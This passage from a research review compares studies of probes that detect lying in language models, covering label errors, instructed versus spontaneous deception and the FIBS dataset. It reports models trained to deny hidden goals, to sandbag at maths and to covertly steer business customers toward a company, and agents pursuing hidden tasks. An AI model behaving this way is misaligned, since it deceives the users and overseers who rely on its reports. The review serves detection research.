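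They found that different kinds of deception need different probes. The standard probe's AUROC averaged 0.689 over ten data sets. The best single alternative averaged 0.721, and choosing the best specialised probe for each data set raised the average to 0.797. But they chose those probes using the test results, which favours the specialised probes. When they chose on half of a data set and tested on the other half, the chosen probe came first again only 45 percent of the time. Probes trained directly on each data set scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so a high score on familiar data is weak evidence that a probe will work on other data.

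### When the labels are wrong

Testing a deception probe requires examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues argue that such examples are lacking.

Some apparent deception may be a reflex. An opossum that plays dead misleads a predator without planning to, whereas a poker player bluffs to influence what an opponent concludes. A model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice may be more like the opossum. Role-play is also ambiguous, because a model told to act as a liar may only be following instructions. A prompt may also change what the model believes, in which case the model can contradict itself across two contexts without lying in either.

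These errors are harder to correct than random noise. If researchers wrongly label role-play as lying, the errors occur only where a persona is present, and the persona is one of the rival concepts. The reliability corrections described earlier would not solve this problem, because they assume that errors are independent of the rivals.

Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and deceptive model outputs compiled by Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues, illustrates the risk that wrong labels will lower a detector's score. Existing detectors performed near chance in many of its settings. Cooney checked one setting where a model is supposed to give wrong answers to avoid helping with something harmful. An automated reviewer disputed the supposedly correct answer for 13 percent of the examples marked honest and 34 percent of those marked as lies. If 34 percent of the "lies" were in fact honest, even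 a perfect detector would have an AUROC of only 0.66 + 0.34/2 = 0.83.

Label errors were also common in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, August 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellows programme. The researchers collected about 200,000 examples in 12 settings. They asked a model a question neutrally, asked again under pressure, and treated a contradiction as a possible lie. When a stronger model reviewed the labels, it changed about 25 percent of them overall and 46 percent of those for "self-sycophancy", in which a model defends a claim because the claim seems to be its own.

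If both sets of labels were balanced and the changes random, 75 percent agreement would correspond to a correlation of 0.50, and 54 percent to 0.08. These correlations are only rough estimates, because many of the changes to sycophancy labels were from "lie" to "honest". The revised labels are presumably better, though the researchers checked them against a person's judgement on only five to ten examples per category.

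Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 models, rather than training linear probes, to read a conversation and answer whether it contained a lie. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 for kinds of lie included in training, but stayed between 0.70 and 0.75 for other kinds, even with more training. A detector trained on one kind of pretended inability transferred to deliberately bad chess, but detectors trained on factual lies did not transfer to role-play. The researchers think the detectors learned surface patterns such as agreement or denial. Label errors could produce the same result, because a detector that learned to predict flawed labels would also score well on familiar data.

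Cooney tried to improve the labels by training models whose hidden beliefs were visible in their written reasoning. One of these models believed the user was a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. When it translated a sentence about going to a bakery into French, it chose feminine word forms, which is evidence that the belief influenced its behaviour beyond the denials.

| Detector | Median AUROC, prompted lies | Median AUROC, trained models |
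|---|---|---|
| Paired-instruction probe | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.93 | 0.62 |

With fixed cut-offs, the median balanced accuracy of the paired-instruction probe fell from 0.85 to 0.52, almost chance. Its AUROC was 0.75, so the scores still contained some information, but the cut-off no longer suited them. A language model that read the hidden reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. The comparison favours this model, though, because Cooney kept only lies where the belief appeared in that reasoning.

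### Spontaneous and instructed deception

In most of these experiments, researchers tell the model to deceive or give it a role that implies deception. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared this approach with scenarios that give Llama 3.1 70B only an incentive to deceive. The labels for the instructed data came from the instructions, while those for the spontaneous data came from a language model that judged whether each response was honest.

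| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 0.981 |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 0.918 |

Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, or that its noisier labels made the probe rely less on features of one setting. Another possible explanation is aliasing. An instruction to deceive predicts the label perfectly, so a probe can learn to recognise the instruction. In the spontaneous data, honest and deceptive responses both follow prompts with an incentive to deceive, which makes that shortcut much less useful. Probes that read only the end of the spontaneous prompts had an AUROC of 0.604, so the prompts did little to predict whether a response would be deceptive.

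The failure was larger than in the binary result when Luikham trained probes to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty. Probes trained on instructed examples identified only 16 percent of spontaneous fabrications and 39 percent of omissions. The labels aren't reliable enough to separate the three categories precisely, since the judge agreed with a person on 85 percent of fabrication ratings and 82 percent of omission ratings.

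A probe can transfer poorly even when the activations contain the relevant information. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-play activations from Llama 3.1 8B. Its AUROCs on two insider-trading data sets and one on deliberate underperformance were 0.874, 0.706 and 0.606. Probes trained on those data sets reached between 0.869 and 0.950. The researchers then broke the role-play activations into their 100 main directions of variation and searched for a small subset that transferred well. With eight to 15 directions, the role-play probe came close to the others. But the search used labels from the new data, which nobody would have for an unfamiliar kind of deception.

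A probe trained on labels that record only truth can still learn to detect something else. When Berger trained truth probes on replies to questions instead of bare statements, the probes flagged 64 to 83 percent of answers that were misleading but not false, up from about half. This makes them better at detecting deception but worse at identifying falsehood. They may have learned to detect replies that avoid the question.

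### Favourable evidence from a larger data set

The strongest results so far come from *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, October 2026). Its training set, FIBS, contains 163,016 conversations and avoids the question of intent by labelling "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes are false. The conversation itself shows what the model should know, for example because a tool has just reported the fact. The researchers estimate that 0.74 percent of the labels are wrong. They also balanced the labels exactly and controlled for conversation length.

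Many examples prevent a probe from relying on an obvious shortcut. The model gives an accurate or inaccurate answer, the user asks whether it was accurate, and the model replies "Yes" or "No". The reply is honest if it is "Yes" after an accurate answer or "No" after an inaccurate one. If all four combinations are equally common, neither the first answer's accuracy nor the word "Yes" predicts honesty by itself, so a probe has to combine them.

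The best probes in this study are small neural networks that read many layers and tokens. In one test, AI agents worked on an ordinary task, and some also had instructions to pursue a hidden one. The best probe detected steps toward the hidden task with an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that read the agents' actions. Steps that an agent took before starting the hidden task counted as negative examples, so detecting the instructions for the hidden task alone would not have been enough.

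Another test comes closer to separating truth from the alternative explanations. It used Cooney's trained models and a new one, each of which denied having a hidden goal. The same denial can be a lie from one model and honest from another, so a probe can't classify it from the text alone. Perceived consensus is also a poor explanation, because people have no view on whether a particular model has been trained to fabricate citations. AUROCs were between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two with beliefs about the user's gender, and 0.63 for one trained to do badly at mathematics.

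Confidence could still explain the probe's performance. Hollinsworth and colleagues also asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the log probabilities of admitting and denying the lie. This simple measure had a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. Without a result for the two combined, there is no evidence in this test that the probe adds anything to confidence. The test may also be easier than real monitoring, because the researchers kept only lies that were recognisable from the model's hidden reasoning.

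The correct label for a denial can depend on context. The new model steered business customers toward a fictional company, Bird Labs, but behaved normally for free users. The probe detected its denials of this goal to business customers with an AUROC of 0.997. For free users, the AUROC was 0.75, and the probe caught only 2 percent of the denials at a cut-off that flagged 2 percent of honest answers. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when talking to free users. If so, its denials to them were wrongly labeled as lies, and the probe was right not to flag most of them.

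### The studies compared

None of these studies measured perceived consensus, so none can show how much of the probe scores truth, consensus and confidence each explain. The last column below gives the share explained by truth alone, where the published results allow a rough estimate.

| Study | Rivals measured or controlled | Independent of the label? | Joint model? | Label reliability | Truth's unique share |
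|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | Statement held constant in training | Truth and popularity yes, instruction no | No | Training label records the instruction, not a lie | Cannot be computed |
| *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* | Likelihood, persona belief, compliance | Only when assistant and persona prompts are pooled | No | Manually checked, but in-character falsehoods count as lies | Roughly 5% to 67% against fit with the prompt; cannot be computed against consensus |
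| Natarajan and colleagues | Prompt, layer, tokens, training facts | These vary between probes, not statements | Only for probe performance | Varies across ten data sets | Cannot be computed |
| Cooney | Prompted and trained lying compared | Partly | No | Beliefs checked in written reasoning | Cannot be computed |
| Hopkins and colleagues | Kind of lie | Labels balanced, surface cues remain | No | About 25% of labels changed on review | Cannot be computed |
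| Luikham | Instruction or incentive | Instruction no, incentive largely | No | 82% to 85% agreement with a person | Cannot be computed |
| Yoo and Skapars | None directly | Unknown | No | Labelled by a language model, ambiguous cases removed | Cannot be computed |
| Berger | Misleading answers that are not false | Partly | No | Answers written or checked by hand | Cannot be computed |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues | Length, wording, the model's own report | Length and wording largely, own report no | No | Estimated 0.74% error in training, less certain for hidden goals | Cannot be computed |
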